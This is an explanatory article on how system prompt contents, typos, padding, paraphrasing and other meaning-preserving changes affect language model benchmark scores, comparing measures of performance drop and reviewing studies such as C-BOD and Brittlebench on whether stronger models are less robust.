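# How changes in system prompts and user wording affect frontier language models, and when stronger models are less robust

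## System prompts, user queries and the ways to measure a drop

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing to predict the next piece of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Companies and researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with known answers, and report the share that each model gets right. A benchmark presents each question in one form, usually with correct spelling and a tidy layout. But users misspell words, write in dialect, drop punctuation, and often reach the model through an app whose developer has already added instructions. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds up when things like these change and the task stays the same. Researchers disagree about whether frontier models, the most capable ones of their time,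 are more or less robust than weaker models. Some of the disagreement is about facts, and some arises because people divide the drop in performance by different numbers.

### From two messages to one sequence

The system prompt is text that a developer or provider places before the conversation to set the model's role, rules and context. Users often cannot see it. The user query is the message a user writes, including its spelling, tone, dialect and layout. The model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, which are the words, word fragments and punctuation marks it handles as units.

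Each model comes with a chat template, the code that joins the messages. It puts control tokens around each message to mark where the message starts and whose it is. In an example from Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, the system prompt tells the model to be a friendly chatbot that always answers in the style of a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template writes a marker for the system role, the pirate instruction, a marker for the user role, the question, and a marker that opens the assistant's reply. The formatted chat is "still just a sequence of tokens", which the model continues in pirate dialect. Two models built from the same base can use different markers, and Hugging Face warns that using the wrong ones makes performance drastically worse.

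A model's input includes text that neither the user nor the model wrote. OpenAI publishes a complete example prompt for gpt-oss, its pair of openly downloadable models. The system message gives the model's identity, the date its training data ends, the current date and the line "Reasoning: high". A separate developer message tells the model to always answer in riddles, and the user's question about the weather in San Francisco follows. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that the word after "Reasoning" controls how long the model works on a problem before it answers, so changing a word or two in the system prompt can change a great deal by design. The model card also ranks the authority of conflicting instructions, with system messages first, followed by developer messages, user messages, assistant messages and tool output.

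Nobody intends the date to have that effect. *The Date You Didn't Set* (Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh, 2026) points out that a template that takes the date from the computer's clock sends different prompts on different days, even though nobody has edited anything. *Dating the Model* (Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues, 2026) calls the insertion hidden because the template or the provider adds the date to whatever system prompt the developer wrote.

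An irrelevant token can change a model's answer because the model computes the probability of every possible next token from the whole sequence so far. Changing one token anywhere in that sequence can shift those probabilities. Usually the answer stays the same. If the model gives option C a probability of 95%, a small shift leaves C on top, but if C has 41% and B has 39%, the same shift can swap them. Small differences can also grow over a long answer, because each token the model produces joins the sequence and influences everything after it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues observed this when they had a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, reason step by step given different dates. The date altered the first few tokens of the reasoning, which led to different lines of argument and different final answers.

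### The changes under study

A perturbation is any deliberate change that a tester makes to a model's input. The table groups the perturbations relevant here and illustrates most of them with variations on one question, "Which planet is closest to the Sun?"

| Change | Example |
|---|---|
| Formatting | "Question: … Answer: …" becomes "QUESTION … ANSWER …" |
| Typos | "Whcih planet is clsoest to the Sun?" |
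| Padding characters | Five line breaks before the question and five after it |
| Paraphrase | "Name the planet that orbits nearest the Sun." |
| Writing style | "yo whats the closest planet 2 the sun" |
| Facts about the user | A line in the system prompt places the user in Lagos instead of Oslo |
| System prompt wording | "You are a helpful assistant." becomes "You are an expert multiple-choice question answerer." |

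Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six system prompts, including an empty one, and the last row shows two of them. They also varied the user's location, and Llama 3.1 8B's exam scores changed with it. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) sorts prompt changes more coarsely, into four groups: changes to words (typos, split or merged words, extra spaces), padding, paraphrase, and augmentation, which adds material such as a persona or an emotional phrase.

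Most of these experiments depend on the change being meaning-preserving, which means that it leaves the task and its correct answer unchanged. Romanou and colleagues use a behavioural definition, under which a change qualifies if the benchmark's official answer stays the same and the information needed to reach it is still there. This definition matches what users expect. A typo can break a familiar word into quite different tokens, which makes the model's input look very different, but a user expects the same reply with or without the typo.

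It is easy to break this condition by accident. For example, splitting or altering the phrase "greater than" in a mathematics question may change the question's logic. Facts about the user need particular care because they change some correct answers and not others. A model's answer to which planet is closest to the Sun should not depend on whether the user lives in Lagos or Oslo, but its answer to "What number do I call for an ambulance?" should. A tester therefore has to establish, for each task, that the correct answer stays the same before calling any change in the output a failure.

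### Two models, several verdicts

The basic experiment tests a model twice. Its score on the original inputs is the clean score, C, and its score on the changed inputs is the perturbed score, P. The absolute drop is C − P, in percentage points, and the relative drop is (C − P)/C.

Suppose that typos lower model A's accuracy from 90% to 85% and model B's from 50% to 47%. A loses more points (5 against 3), but B loses a slightly larger share of its original score (6.0% against 5.6%). A's mistakes rise by 50%, from 10 to 15 per hundred questions, while B's rise by 6%, from 50 to 53.

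Multiple-choice questions call for one more adjustment. The chance floor is the score that guessing earns, such as 25% on four-option questions. A model that starts at 27% is only two points above that floor, so it will show a tiny drop however badly the typos affect it. One remedy is to subtract the floor from the clean score before dividing. If A and B took a four-option test, A had 65 points above the floor and lost 5 of them, while B had 25 and lost 3.

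| Measure | Model A (90 to 85) | Model B (50 to 47) | Larger loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | 5 points | 3 points | A |
| Relative drop | 5.6% | 6.0% | B |
| Rise in errors | 50% | 6% | A |
| Relative drop above a 25% chance floor | 7.7% | 12.0% | B |

All four rows are correct, and they describe the same two events. "Model A is less robust than model B" has no meaning without a named measure, and the best measure depends on the purpose. A company that already runs A and pays for each mistake should care about the 50%. Someone who wants to know how much of a model's ability survives bad spelling should look at the relative drop, after subtracting the floor if there is one. Someone choosing between the two models should remember that A with typos still beats B without them by 35 points.

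The same calculation can measure differences between groups of users instead of the effect of typos. The group gap is the difference in score between the best-served and worst-served groups on the same tasks, and it appears again in the discussion of fairness tests.

### Flips

Every measure so far compares total scores, which can hide changes in individual answers. A flip is a question whose answer changes from correct to wrong, or from wrong to correct, after a perturbation. If model A took 100 questions, its 5-point drop might mean that five answers went from correct to wrong and no others flipped, or that fifteen went from correct to wrong and ten from wrong to correct. The drop is the same, but the model is far less predictable in the second case.

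The second pattern is common. Zahran and colleagues ran six openly downloadable models on four benchmarks and changed only the date in the system prompt. Between two plausible dates, a median of 6.6% of questions flipped between right and wrong, but accuracy changed by only about 2 points because most of the flips cancelled out. Counting flips still leaves out cases where one wrong answer changes to another. On the two benchmarks where they could compare extracted answers, the answer changed on a median of 1.4 times as many questions as flipped.

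Flip counts also make weak models look more robust than they are. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis on training models to resist changes of wording, notes that a question a model gets wrong under every wording adds no variation. Sadrieh therefore computes variation only over questions that the model answers correctly under at least one wording. Romanou and colleagues instead split the total variation in a model's results into a part due to the difficulty of the questions and a part due to wording.

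### Worst-case scores

A tester who tries many wordings gets many perturbed scores and has to summarize them. The obvious choice is to average them. The alternative is to report the worst-case score, which is the lowest score across the wordings. This score depends a good deal on whether the tester looks for the lowest score on the whole test or on each question separately.

A tester can calculate a worst-case score for the whole test by finding the single wording that gives the lowest total, or question by question, by taking the lowest result among each question's wordings and averaging those minima. The per-question score can never be higher than the whole-test score, and it is often much lower, because a wording that causes a model to fail one question may not affect its answer to another. In Sadrieh's tests of four models, a single template was rarely the best or the worst across all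 examples, and the interaction between wording and question accounted for 54% of the variability on average.

Romanou and colleagues report the drop in a model's score on the whole test. For each group of perturbations, they take the clean score and subtract the score under the most damaging perturbation in the group. Their "drop" for word-level changes is therefore the loss from the worst such change, and a typical change may cause a smaller loss.

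A worst-case score can only fall or stay the same as the tester tries more wordings, so a fair comparison of two models needs the same number of attempts for each. Chance also lowers the score. Suppose a model's output is partly random, and it answers each question correctly nine times out of ten, whatever the wording. If a tester asks it a question eleven times, the probability that all eleven answers are correct is 0.9 to the eleventh power, or about 31%. Its per-question worst-case score would be about 31% against an average of 90%, even though wording has no effect on its accuracy. A per-question worst-case score is much more informative beside the score from repeating the unchanged prompt eleven times, which would show how much of the drop comes from chance.

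### The early findings

Two studies did much to shape the debate. Both tested models that are now long out of date, and later sections describe how newer models perform.

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts (colons, spaces, line breaks, capital letters and the numbering of options). They used 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and gave the model one or five solved examples before each question. They measured the spread, which is the score under the best format minus the score under the worst. The spread reached 76 points on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model from Meta, but the median across tasks and models was 7.5 points with ten random formats per task.

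In one of their tasks, the model has to choose which of four types of stereotype a short passage contains. Accuracy was 4.3% with colons after the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without them. Guessing would be right 25% of the time, so the colons must have steered the model towards wrong answers rather than just reducing it to guessing. No format was good in general, since one that worked well for one model often did not work well for another.

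A larger search over 320 formats found a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56 for GPT-3.5, then a widely used OpenAI model. LLaMA-2-70B, a much larger version of LLaMA-2-13B, had a median of 17.1 points in a similar search, but the comparison is shaky because Sclar and colleagues scored its answers and GPT-3.5's by different methods. They also estimate that testing twenty formats instead of ten would widen the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks.

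Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*, argued for reporting a model's lowest score across fluent paraphrases of a query. Ordinary users have one question and no answer key, they reasoned, so they cannot search for the wording that works best, and the lowest score is the level they can count on. The researchers had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each query, checked and corrected them by hand, and ran seven models on all eleven versions. The score was a win rate, the estimated probability that a judge model prefers the model's answer to GPT-4 Turbo's, so 50% means parity.

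Llama-2-70B-chat scored 32.2% on the original queries, 9.4% on the worst paraphrase of each query, and 54.9% on the best. The 45.5-point gap between the worst and best scores became the study's best-known number, but only about half of it is a drop from the original wording. Different models rarely shared the same worst paraphrase, so people couldn't simply learn which ones to avoid.

Cao and colleagues also concluded that larger models were no steadier, because the standard deviation across paraphrases rose from 13.3 points for the 7B version of Llama 2 to 15.6 for the 70B version. That is an absolute measure, and in their own data the ranking reverses on a relative one, as it did for models A and B. From the original queries to the worst paraphrases, the 7B model fell by 20.2 points, or 79% of its starting score, while the 70B model fell by 22.9 points, or 71%. The 70B model also had the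 highest worst-case score of all seven models.

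## Rephrased exam questions and larger drops in higher-scoring models

Cohen-Inger, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Forget What You Know about LLMs Evaluations*, make the most direct claim that stronger models are more sensitive to wording. They reworded the questions in a well-known exam and gave both versions to 32 models. Most models did worse on the new version, and higher-scoring models tended to lose more. The researchers concluded that models owe part of their high scores to the exam's familiar wording. The losses are real but may have other causes, and among the strongest models in the study, higher-scoring models tended to lose less.

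### The experiment

The exam was MMLU, a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, including law, chemistry and history. DeepSeek 3 and Claude 3.5 Haiku each rephrased every question, with instructions to keep the meaning, the reading level and all technical terms. For example, "The coronal suture joins the?" became "The coronal suture connects which bones?" The answer options stayed the same, and the models taking the exam had to reply with a single letter.

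Cohen-Inger and colleagues call this procedure the Chameleon Benchmark Overfit Detector, or C-BOD. A model overfits a benchmark when it learns quirks of the test questions instead of the skill they should measure. C-BOD has a setting for how strongly to distort the wording. When a language model does the rewording, this setting is the model's temperature, which controls how random its word choices are. Claude ran at 0.5 and DeepSeek at 1.0, and the researchers treat DeepSeek's version as the heavier distortion. But by their own similarity measure, DeepSeek stayed closer to the original questions (0.88 against Claude's 0.83, where 1 is the closest match), so the versions are better treated as two separate rewordings than as lighter and heavier distortions.

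A model might do slightly worse on the reworded exam by bad luck. To rule this out, the researchers used McNemar's test, which ignores every question whose result stayed the same and looks only at the flips. Call the number of answers that went from correct to wrong b, and the number that went from wrong to correct c. If rewording has no overall effect, b and c should be about equal. The test computes

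(b − c)² / (b + c)

and a result above 3.84 would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. Suppose 60 answers go from correct to wrong and 40 go the other way. The result is 20²/100 = 4, which just passes. If the numbers are 210 and 190, the model has still lost 20 questions overall, but the result is 20²/400 = 1, which is unremarkable.

C-BOD labels a model as overfitted if it passes this threshold and b is larger than c. McNemar's test can show that a loss is probably not due to chance, but not what caused it, so the result alone doesn't establish overfitting.

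### Who lost more

Of the 27 open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download), 22 did significantly worse on Claude's version and 20 did significantly worse on DeepSeek's. No model did significantly better on either. Among the models with significant losses, the average drop was 2.75% on Claude's version and 2.78% on DeepSeek's. Across all 27 models, the reported average drops were 2.15% and 1.87%, respectively.

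These drops are relative to each model's score on the original wording. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, answered 6,656 questions correctly in the original wording and 124 fewer in Claude's wording. That is a relative drop of 1.86% and an absolute drop of about 0.9 percentage points.

As in the experiments with dates, many flips cancelled out. Llama-3B, a small model from Meta, had a net loss of 89 correct answers on Claude's version, which was not significant under McNemar's test. For a loss of that size not to be significant, the result must have changed on at least 89²/3.84, or about 2,060, questions. That is nearly 15% of the exam, although the score fell by only 0.6 points.

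To relate the drops to model size, Cohen-Inger and colleagues fitted a line to the results on Claude's version:

relative drop (%) = 0.609 × ln(parameters in billions) + 1.303

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and ln is the natural logarithm. The line gives a drop of about 1.3% for a model with 1 billion parameters (1B) and 3.3% for one with 27B. Each doubling in size adds about 0.4 percentage points to the drop.

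The open-weight models range from about 1B to 27B parameters, and only one is larger than 15B, so the line is a poor guide to frontier models. It also fits the data loosely. Refitting it to the published figures gives almost the same slope, but size accounts for a little under a fifth of the variation between models. Qwen-1.5B, which scored only 38%, had the largest drop on Claude's version (4.6%), while the much larger Qwen3-14B lost 1.5%. Some of the published figures are also wrong or duplicated. For example, Gemma-4B's two listed scores are 12 points apart, but its listed drop is 2.8%.

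The researchers found a similar pattern when they plotted the drops against accuracy, with the largest drops mostly among models that scored above 60%. But they also tested five proprietary OpenAI models on Claude's version, and those results look quite different. The table lists these models from lowest to highest original score, with the rise in errors calculated from the two scores.

| Model | Original score | Reworded score | Relative drop | Rise in errors |
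|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-nano | 69.7% | 67.5% | 3.1% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 72.4% | 3.5% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 83.9% | 81.5% | 2.9% | 15% |
| GPT-5-nano | 86.6% | 84.3% | 2.7% | 17% |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 88.4% | 2.4% | 23% |

The most accurate model is the least sensitive by C-BOD's measure, the relative drop. Cohen-Inger and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that newer training methods help models generalize. However, GPT-5-mini had the largest rise in errors.

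Trends among small models may not hold for larger ones. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models five paraphrases of each question from six benchmarks and measured how often each model chose the same answer for every version. Accuracy correlated negatively with consistency among models of up to 15B parameters (−0.51) but positively among models from 16B to 150B (+0.79).

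Very weak models can appear robust to rephrasing because their answers barely depend on the question. The bottom six models in Lunardi and colleagues' study have almost identical scores, between 22% and 27% on every benchmark, as they would if each always picked the same option. All but one of C-BOD's open-weight models are in the smaller size group, where this effect is strongest. Most of the 34 models in Lunardi and colleagues' study lost accuracy on paraphrased questions, including 28 on MMLU, but their ranking hardly changed.

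*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found that larger models were more consistent across wordings, even within a size range close to C-BOD's. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it measured how often a model's result on the original question differed from its most common result across all the wordings. This mismatch rate fell from 17.7% for Qwen3 0.6B to 4.1% for Qwen3 32B.

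The evidence for the opposite trend in larger models is weak. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy M and Karmakar, 2026) tested six models on 100 MMLU questions and on GPT-4o's paraphrases of them. The top scorer, Qwen3-235B, fell from 83.3% to 69.8%, while GPT-4o rose from 58.8% to 67.7%. With so few questions, chance can move a score by several points, and a model that was lucky on the original wording will tend to score lower on the paraphrases. DeepSeek-R1, a capable reasoning model, scored only 29% on the original questions, which suggests an error in running or scoring the test.

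### Memorised wording as an explanation

MMLU dates from 2020, and copies of its questions appear widely on the web pages that developers collect for training. This can cause contamination, the presence of benchmark questions or near copies of them in a model's training data. Cohen-Inger and colleagues are mainly concerned that a model may come to rely on a benchmark's typical phrasing and format even if it hasn't memorised the exact questions. In either case, familiar wording could lead the model to the right answer, and new wording could remove that cue. The researchers also point to earlier findings that larger models memorise more of their training text word for word, which would explain why larger models' scores drop more when questions are rephrased.

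Training can make models favour a particular wording. *Hubble* (2025), which introduces a set of models for studying memorisation, included one sentence from each pair of paraphrases in the training data and then compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. The models began to favour the sentence from their training data after as few as four repetitions. However, this preference is a much weaker effect than being unable to answer a question in the less familiar wording.

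Training on a question can also help a model answer other wordings of it. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) trained Llama-2-13B on reworded MMLU questions and tested it on the originals. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9%, about the same as GPT-4's at the time. Developers usually look for contamination by searching for runs of identical words, a method that missed the reworded copies. When Yang and colleagues looked for such copies in real training sets, they found matches for only about 0.5% of MMLU's questions in two collections, but a sample of a large programming collection contained matches for 19% of HumanEval, a coding benchmark.

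*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) later found far more contamination in the published training data of the model Olmo 3. The researchers looked for items that would teach a model to solve a test problem, even if the wording was completely different. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of a set of competition problems from CodeForces. No standard filter they tried caught more than 6.5% of these items.

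Contamination is therefore common, but much of the advantage it gives may remain when questions are reworded. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) took ten models that had passed three contamination checks, trained them on benchmark questions, and compared their results before and after. Mild contamination changed the result on 11.8% of the original MMLU questions and 11.2% of the questions in a version with synonyms swapped in. A heavily contaminated model could show little or no drop on C-BOD, so a small drop is not evidence that a model is clean.

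Sun and colleagues also tried the reworded questions on the ten models before contaminating them. Synonyms flipped 6.5% of the results and changes to sentence structure flipped 9%, so models can evidently be sensitive to wording without having memorised the test. Faghih and colleagues report that models often fail a question in its original wording and then answer a paraphrase correctly, which memorisation of the original cannot explain. Memorised wording could explain why more answers change from right to wrong (b in McNemar's test) than from wrong to right (c), but not why there are many changes in both directions.

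Cohen-Inger and colleagues tested six models on GPQA, a set of 546 difficult reasoning questions that they think has had little influence on training so far. Several scores dropped much more than on MMLU, although a less familiar benchmark should produce smaller drops if memorised wording were the main cause. At the lowest distortion setting, Gemma 2B lost 14.9% of its score and Gemma 7B lost 10.6%, while Qwen 4B, the most accurate model, lost 3.9%.

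The researchers rightly warn that the test is small and the scores are low. Gemma 2B's drop amounts to 28 questions, and two of the models scored below the 25% chance floor. Even so, the GPQA results don't support the memorisation explanation or suggest that higher-scoring models lose more. Lunardi and colleagues did find that more models lost accuracy on older benchmarks, which have had more time to leak into training data, but the correlation was weak and not significant, with only six benchmarks.

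### Damaged questions as an explanation

Another explanation requires no memorisation at all. Rewording can damage a question, for example by removing a detail that the answer depends on. Suppose this makes a share e of the questions unanswerable, and that models can only guess at them. A model with accuracy a would have answered a share a of those questions correctly, and now it gets only the chance floor, g. Its score falls by

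e × (a − g)

With e = 3% and g = 25%, a model at 85% loses 0.03 × 60 = 1.8 points, and a model at 40% loses 0.03 × 15 = 0.45 points. The stronger model loses four times as much only because it had more correct answers to lose. Its relative drop is also larger, at 2.1% compared with 1.1% for the weaker model. With enough questions, C-BOD would flag both models as overfitted and rank the stronger one as more sensitive, even though neither had memorised anything.

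The table compares this prediction with the losses that Cohen-Inger and colleagues measured on Claude's version.

| Model | Original score | Predicted loss if e = 3% | Measured loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1B | 28.1% | 0.1 points | 0.0 points |
| Qwen-1.5B | 38.2% | 0.4 points | 1.8 points |
| Llama-3B | 56.1% | 0.9 points | 0.6 points |
| Yi-6B | 63.2% | 1.1 points | 2.6 points |
| Qwen3-14B | 66.9% | 1.3 points | 1.0 points |
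| GPT-4o-mini | 75.0% | 1.5 points | 2.6 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 90.6% | 2.0 points | 2.2 points |

If 3% of the questions were damaged, this would explain nearly all of GPT-5-mini's loss. But it would not explain why Yi-6B lost more than twice as much as Qwen3-14B, which had a slightly higher score. On DeepSeek's version, Llama-3B gained 49 correct answers, whereas the formula predicts a loss of about 130. Either DeepSeek damaged far fewer than 3% of the questions, or its rewording made others easier for that model. Damaged questions can make drops tend to be larger in stronger models, but differences between models of similar accuracy need another explanation. Memorised wording is one possibility, which a later section compares with others.

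The effect of damaged questions depends on e. Cohen-Inger and colleagues first checked their rewordings with an automatic measure of similarity, then had an OpenAI reasoning model judge whether an expert would give the same answer to both versions. The model rejected 1–2% of the rewordings. People reviewed these and any with a low similarity score, about 20% of MMLU in total, and had them rewritten until they passed. The judge model eventually accepted every rewording, so e is close to zero if its judgments were correct. Even with e = 1%, GPT-5-mini would lose only about 0.7 of its 2.2 points to damaged questions.

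This reply is serious, but it relies heavily on the judge model because people reviewed only 20% of the questions. The researchers print six examples of rewordings that caused a model to fail, and at least two are doubtful. In a mathematics question, "7 divided by the reciprocal of the larger integer" became seven divided by the larger integer, which is a different equation. In a law question, "he will most likely be found..." became "what is the most probable outcome?" The researchers say the model failed on the law question because the new version was more open-ended, which suggests that the rewording changed the question.

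A rewording can also make a question harder without changing its meaning. One biology question asked which option is "NOT a characteristic of bacteria", and the reworded version asked which option "fails to represent a defining trait of bacterial organisms". The correct answer is the same, so a check for equal meaning doesn't catch the added difficulty, but people would probably make more mistakes on the second version too.

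Faghih and colleagues' study gives an idea of how many faulty paraphrases get past automatic checks. Its paraphrases had to pass a judge model and a second automatic filter. Five people reviewed about 1,250 of the question pairs and disagreed with the automatic verdict on 2% to 8% of them, depending on the benchmark. An e of 3% is therefore plausible for rewordings that only a model has checked, although C-BOD's extra human review should have lowered e somewhat.

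The researchers then repeated their GSM8K analysis with GPT-5 as an additional judge, keeping only the paraphrases that both judges accepted. Disagreement with the human reviewers fell from 7.6% to about 2.3%. The mismatch rate fell from 3.1% to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but barely changed for GPT-3.5, a much weaker model, going from 12.7% to 12.8%. Faulty paraphrases seem to have caused a large part of the stronger models' apparent inconsistency and almost none of the weaker model's. Cohen-Inger and colleagues have published their reworded questions, so other researchers could apply a second judge to them to see how much of the C-BOD trend remains.

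## Typos, padding and paraphrases given to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5

Most of the models tested on the reworded MMLU exam were small. Brittlebench, which Romanou and colleagues at Meta revised in October 2026, covers more kinds of change and includes two models that were at the frontier in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. Its results give little support to the idea that stronger models lose more performance. Of the eight models in the main experiment, Claude Opus 4.5 lost the least on average and the lowest-scoring model lost the most. GPT-5's rank depends on how one averages the losses.

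### The perturbations and the checks on meaning

The other six models are open-weight versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3 (three sizes) and Meta's Llama 3 (three versions). All eight answered multiple-choice questions from six benchmarks: MMLU, ARC (school science), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), MathQA, LogiQA and GPQA. Romanou and colleagues tested the models on the original questions, then applied fifteen perturbations from the four groups described earlier, one at a time. The word-level changes include adding spaces around punctuation and deleting common short words such as "of" and "to". Padding puts five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the prompt, and one kind of augmentation adds a paraphrase that explains the question. GPT-4o wrote three versions of each question for the paraphrase group, one with different words, one with a different sentence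 structure and one with no rules.

Some of the tests alter the prompt heavily. The typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of a typo, and the extra-spaces setting inserts up to ten spaces after roughly one character in ten. Few people make that many errors, so ordinary misspelling probably hurts performance less than these tests do.

The researchers checked the four word-level changes most likely to damage a question: typos, deleted words, merged words and split words. GPT-5, using more reasoning than in the main experiment, reviewed 2,400 altered questions and found five that had lost something needed for the answer, a preservation rate of 99.8%. If that rate is right, damaged questions explain almost none of the losses. Three experts labelled a smaller sample and agreed with GPT-5 on 94% of it, so the true rate of damage could be somewhat higher.

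*perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes an IBM tool that applies similar changes, and reports a stricter check in which Llama-3.3-70B judged directly whether the old and new texts meant the same. It judged the meaning unchanged in every padded text but in only 74% of those with word-level changes. This is compatible with the 99.8% figure, which covers only whether the changes preserve the answer.

### Losses by model and kind of change

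The table gives the drops in percentage points, averaged over the six benchmarks. Each group's figure is the drop from its most damaging change, and the last column averages the four groups.

| Model | Clean score | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrase | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2.58 |
| GPT-5 | 74.0% | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 | 5.13 |
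| Qwen-32b | 81.5% | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 3.57 |
| Qwen-8b | 78.5% | 8.5 | 16.5 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 6.63 |
| Qwen-4b | 75.7% | 9.3 | 7.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | 4.60 |
| Llama3.3-70b | 66.4% | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 4.23 |
| Llama3.1-70b | 64.7% | 7.1 | 10.5 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 5.72 |
| Llama3.1-8b | 43.5% | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 | 11.45 |

In Romanou and colleagues' table, GPT-5 has the largest absolute decline only for paraphrases, although they write that it shows the largest declines. Llama3.1-8b declined slightly more than GPT-5 on word-level changes and far more on augmentation, and GPT-5 had the smallest decline of any model on padding. GPT-5's average decline is the fourth largest of the eight models.

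The claim has some support, though. If one averages the drops from all fifteen changes instead of taking the worst in each group, GPT-5 loses 4.1 points, second only to Llama3.1-8b at 4.7, while Claude Opus 4.5 loses 1.5. GPT-5 loses a moderate amount under nearly every change, while some open-weight models lose a lot under one or two, especially quotation marks, and little under the rest. GPT-5 was therefore less robust than Claude Opus 4.5 in most of these tests, but not the least robust model. The gap between the two is uncertain for word-level changes, where resampling the six benchmarks gave overlapping 95% intervals for the loss, 4.1 to 17.2 points for GPT-5 and 4.2 to 10.1 for Claude.

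GPT-5's losses were also surprisingly similar across the changes. Every change except padding lowered its score by at least 3.5 points. Adding spaces around punctuation lowered it by 3.7 points, compared with at most 1.1 for any other model. GPT-5 may be sensitive to all these changes for the same reason, but something else could have differed between its runs. The experiment had only one run for each version, so running the original questions again would help distinguish between these explanations.

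GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning and had a lower clean score than Qwen-4b, a model with about 4 billion parameters. These figures are therefore weak evidence about GPT-5 with its usual reasoning. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models.

The study's best-known figure, a loss of about 21%, comes from Llama3.1-8b, which fell from 43.5% to 21.9% when quotation marks surrounded the prompt. Tran quotes a maximum of 12% for the same study, but the October revision gives the higher number. The model scored 10.7% with the same padding when solved examples came before the question. Random guessing would score higher on four-option questions, so the model probably often failed to put its answer in the tags that the scoring program looked for. A later section examines how much sensitivity comes from scoring.

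Models can fail in other ways on open-ended tasks. On the coding benchmark HumanEval, word-level changes lowered Qwen-32b's score from 37.2% to 0.9% and Llama3.3-70b's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models copied the broken spelling into their programs, writing "numbe r" where the code needed "number", so the programs would not run even when the logic was sound. On GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, padding lowered Qwen-32b's score by 44.6 points, while augmentation raised Llama3.3-70b's by 11.8.

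### Why typos do more harm than extra words

Word-level changes lowered every model's score in Brittlebench by at least 6.5 points. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a likely cause, which is that typos break familiar words into unusual tokens. They altered one character in 10% of the words, replacing it with one from a neighbouring key or swapping it with the next letter. For comparison, they inserted fillers such as "um", which lengthen the prompt but leave its words intact. Qwen3.5-9B scored 84.5% on clean GSM8K problems, 84.0% with fillers, 70.6% with neighbouring-key typos and 56.9% with swapped letters.

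The harm depends on where the typo falls. In another experiment, Zhu and colleagues used mathematics problems that contained an irrelevant sentence. Swapping letters in the relevant text lowered four models' scores by an average of 21.0 points, compared with 2.5 points for swaps in the irrelevant sentence. A reader can often work out a damaged word from the words around it, but a quantity may appear only once, which makes it harder to recover.

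Some of these edits also changed the task. Turning 18 into 81 changes the correct answer, and the model cannot detect the change. Of the questions that the models had first answered correctly, they got 77% wrong when a swap altered a number and 33% wrong when it did not. Brittlebench protects equations and mathematical expressions from typos, so this problem affects its results less.

### Synonyms and sentence structure

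Apart from GPT-5, no model in Brittlebench lost more than 1.2 points to paraphrases. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) found larger average losses when it tested 23 models on two versions of MMLU reworded by Llama-3.3-70B. Replacing words with synonyms lowered scores by an average of 7.72 points. Keeping the words but rearranging the sentences, for example by turning active clauses into passive ones, lowered them by only 1.64.

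Poor synonyms probably explain part of the contrast. In one question, the task is to identify which approach expresses Abraham Maslow's idea that some motives matter more to survival than others. The correct option, "Hierarchy of needs", became "Ladder of necessities", and "Expectancy-value" became "Anticipation-benefit". The originals are names of psychological theories, so a student who knew the material could reasonably fail to recognise the reworded versions. Kostić and colleagues had told the model to preserve technical terms, but it replaced these.

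Larger models tended to lose more points on MMLU when words were replaced with synonyms, with a correlation of 0.84 between the loss and the logarithm of model size. This doesn't necessarily show that larger models are less robust, because smaller models' original scores were closer to the 25% chance floor, so they had less to lose. The table therefore divides each model's loss by the part of its original score above that floor.

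| Model | Original score | Loss from synonyms | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 38.8% | 2.7 points | 20% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 57.2% | 5.7 points | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 8.1 points | 21% |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.0% | 9.3 points | 17% |
| GPT-OSS-120b | 86.1% | 9.7 points | 16% |

The absolute loss more than triples from top to bottom, while the share lost stays between 16% and 21% and is lowest for the strongest model. This is roughly what we would expect if the synonyms spoiled the same fraction of questions for every model.

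On two tasks where guessing scores close to zero, larger models' scores tended to drop less. The correlation between model size and the drop was −0.47 on SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage, and −0.67 on AMEGA, where it writes answers about clinical cases. Kostić and colleagues conclude that the effect of size depends on the task. Differences in the score a model can get by guessing may be a large part of the reason.

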